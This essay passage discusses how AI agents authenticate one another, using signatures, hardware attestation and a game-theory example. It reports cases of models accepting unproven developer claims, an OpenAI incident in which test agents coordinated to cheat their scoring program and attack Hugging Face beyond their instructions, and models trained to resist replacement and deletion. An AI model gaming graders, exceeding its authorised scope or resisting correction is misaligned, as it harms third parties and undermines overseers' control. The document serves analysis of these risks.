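Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 respond when a person claims authority over them without proof. All five refused to accept the claim on its own. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write questions that would tell a developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

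Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked some questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. The other three wrote a test, read the answers and accepted the person as a developer, and one of them, Qwen, welcomed the person back.

The answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations. Some of Mistral's questions were about undisclosed data and private deployment details, so the model was grading answers it had no way to check. Abbas and Xu do not report how many times they ran each conversation, so their results show that these three models can make the mistake, but not how often.

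Accepting the claim did not seem to give the person any extra access. For Qwen and Mistral, the only evidence is the models' own answers when asked. Llama was tested more directly and still refused to reveal server names, passwords and similar secrets, though it claimed to see details of its own computer, some of which were wrong.

The mistake could do more damage if other software relied on it. An agent might save "this user is a developer" in its memory, and a later program might treat that note as fact. Abbas and Xu therefore want identity to come only from a component outside the model. They suggest that every recorded role should include who issued it and when it expires, in fields the model's text cannot alter.

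The experiment was about developers, but a quiz to identify copies would have the same flaw. Questions about a model's training or habits test what the other agent knows, and an outsider could get the answers by asking a real copy the same questions.

### People posing as agents

A person can also pose as one of the AIs. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026, along with reports that people were writing some of the posts. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, confirms that people could post there, because the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person.

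Wiz also found a fault that exposed the credentials of every registered agent. Anyone who found them could have posted as any agent on the site. The same fault let outsiders change existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook fixed the problems a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

It is much harder to say how often people did pose as agents. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots. The count shows how easily one person could create a crowd of agents, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the posts, because owners may leave their agents to write their own.

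A site could try to keep people out with tasks that only an AI can finish quickly. That would stop someone typing by hand, but not someone who has a model write the replies. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that an AI had answered, not that the AI was a copy of a particular model.

### How OpenAI's test agents judged one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board. They looked for ways to cheat the program that would score their work, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find clues about that program.

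In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found some evidence of how the agents judged one another's messages.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents on the board called each other "exact duplicates", they meant they had the same task, not the same weights.

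Newcomers found it easy to join the board. A new agent told PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board, that it had the same task and far more of its budget left. PHASEONE10841 quickly decided to send its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its account of itself was true, but an impostor could have written the same message.

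For most of the period, the name on a message was the only way to identify its sender, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. A different agent worried that someone might be doing this on purpose. Some agents then began to sign their messages with secret keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. That is less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages from the whole period, though signing began only on the last day.

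Several of the early signed messages were orders to proceed or to wait. An order may need a signature more than a factual claim does, because agents can often test a claim themselves. When one agent reported a way to get data out of Hugging Face, another repeated the method before many others adopted it. Agents can't test an order to wait in that way, because its authority depends on who sent it.

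The signatures only helped agents that checked them. Some agents did check, but at least one wondered whether to verify a signed message and then seems to have acted on it without verifying it.

None of this shows a successful impostor. The one impersonation that Wijk and colleagues describe in detail was an accident, and when they traced messages to the agents that wrote them, a name usually belonged to a single agent. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on the board, to read most of the transcripts, and warn that it may have made errors they missed.

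A rival AI would probably have found this board easier to join than a person would. The messages were strings of abbreviations with little context, yet other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A rival model trained in much the same way might therefore keep up without the help a person would need.

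### What a secret key proves

The best reason to doubt that AI copies will be as easy to fool as insects is that they can use private keys, and insects have nothing similar. An agent can keep a private key secret and publish a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible. To stop an impostor from reusing an old signature, the checking agent can send a new random number and ask for a signature on that.

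An impostor would then gain nothing by copying an agent's name or style. Signatures would also have exposed any change to a signed Moltbook post, because the old signature would no longer match the new text. They make it harder to frame a real copy as well, because a destructive order posted in its name would lack a valid signature and the other copies would have reason to doubt it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the message, but not who that is. The agents on OpenAI's board made their own keys, and nobody they already trusted had vouched for those keys. A signature could therefore show that two messages came from the same keyholder, but not that the keyholder was the agent it had first claimed to be. Young paper wasps that learn a usurper's odour from the nest have a similar problem. A company can avoid this problem by using its own key, which its AI copies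 know from the start, to sign each copy's public key.

Keys can also leak. Suppose 1,000 copies share one key, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it during a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks the key is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and after that an outsider can pose as any of them. If each copy has its own key, the company should still expect about one leak a year, but it exposes only one copy, and the company can cancel that key without affecting the rest. Special hardware can also hold a key so that the agent can use it without being able to read it or send it to anyone. Leaks are a realistic worry, since some of the private messages that Moltbook exposed contained keys to other services.

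Keys offer much less protection against the people who run the machines. An operator who finds its agents cooperating without permission could try to regain control by copying the keys they had made for themselves and posting orders under their names. Shutting the agents down would often be simpler, but if some were running on computers the operator could not reach, a false order to wait might delay them.

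### What attestation proves

Hardware attestation can show what kind of software is using a key, which the key alone cannot. When a computer loads a program, a protected part of the chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. The chip signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. Another agent can check the signature and compare the hash with the one it expects. If the hash also covers the model's weights, a match is good evidence that the machine loaded that exact model.

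This would correct both mistakes that copies make when they judge by style. A copy that writes like a pirate would pass, and a different model would fail however well it wrote.

The proof still depends on the chip and its manufacturer. It also has to be tied to the conversation, or an outsider could show a report from a real copy's machine while writing the messages somewhere else. One solution is for the attested program to create a new key when it starts and include the public half in the report. Other agents then accept only messages signed with that key.

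Attestation confirms which software a machine loaded, not whether the software is safe or what somebody later tells it to do.

### CliqueBot

CliqueBot, a simple program from game theory, shows what copies gain and lose by cooperating only with exact matches. It reads its opponent's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. With the points used earlier, CliqueBot gets 3 against a copy and at least 1 against anyone else, so no opponent can take advantage of it.

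CliqueBot does not need to keep its code secret. An outsider that copies the whole program becomes a CliqueBot, so it cooperates too. If the outsider changes even one line to cheat, the codes no longer match and CliqueBot defects.

The same strictness makes CliqueBot reject programs that would have been perfectly good partners. A single extra space in the code is enough, even if it has no effect on what the program does. Suppose a company is updating its agents and *k* versions are in use in equal numbers. Each agent cooperates only with its own version, so its average score is

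3 × 1/*k* + 1 × (1 − 1/*k*) = 1 + 2/*k*.

The average is 3 with one version, 2 with two versions, and 1.2 with ten, even though all the agents work for the same company.

The company could tell its agents to accept every version, at the risk of letting in an impostor that looks like one of them. With two versions and these points, the tolerant rule does better as long as fewer than half of all opponents are successful impostors. If an agent loses 100 points when fooled, instead of earning zero, the rule does better only when they make up less than about 1% of opponents. The same tradeoff sets a worker ant's acceptance threshold. A list of approved versions, each with its own hash, would avoid much of this tradeoff if the company keeps the list up to date and outsiders cannot add to it.

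A greater difficulty is that a language model's weights don't fully determine its behaviour, as CliqueBot's code does. Its behaviour also depends on its system prompt and whatever else it has read. Matching weights therefore don't guarantee cooperation, but if copies compare everything, including their conversations, almost no two working agents will match.

Game theorists have also designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, whatever its code looks like. This would solve the problem with versions, but no known method can prove that a large language model will cooperate.

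### A real copy that works for someone else

An outsider can often run a real copy of a trusted AI, so it may not need to impersonate one. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can use them. Others keep the weights private but sell access, and each customer can give the model its own instructions. Copies of the same model may therefore work for competing firms or for a thief, and a check on weights alone would accept them all.

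The company could have the system prompt attested too. But agents that do different jobs need different prompts, so someone would have to approve each one. And an approved agent can still read a message or web page that changes what it does.

Something like this happened on OpenAI's board. The agents' original instructions were to attack only a particular test program, and only through one specified weakness. On the board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents. Of 533 agents already on the board before the attack on Hugging Face took off, more than 90% joined it.

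Messages from other agents were probably only part of why agents joined. An AI system labelled every motive expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 wanted the scoring program or information about it, which could have helped them with their own tasks, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. The comparison with captured ants is also loose, because these agents joined others like themselves and no outsider had seized them.

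One agent judged another's activity malicious and did not join the attack. Instances of both models did join, so whichever model this agent ran, it almost certainly chose differently from many of its own copies. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (an attempt to manipulate a person into helping). Agents with the same weights can therefore disagree about what to do, even when no outsider is trying to divide them.

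Training can also redirect a copy, and a small amount may be enough. Hao and Ho found that models trained to identify with their weights became more protective of them, rejecting a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did.

Unlike new instructions, training changes the weights, so attestation would detect it. But attestation only compares the weights with a recorded hash. If someone altered the model before the company recorded its hash, every altered copy would pass and a copy with the original weights would fail, much as a captured ant will attack free-living workers from the nest she was stolen from.
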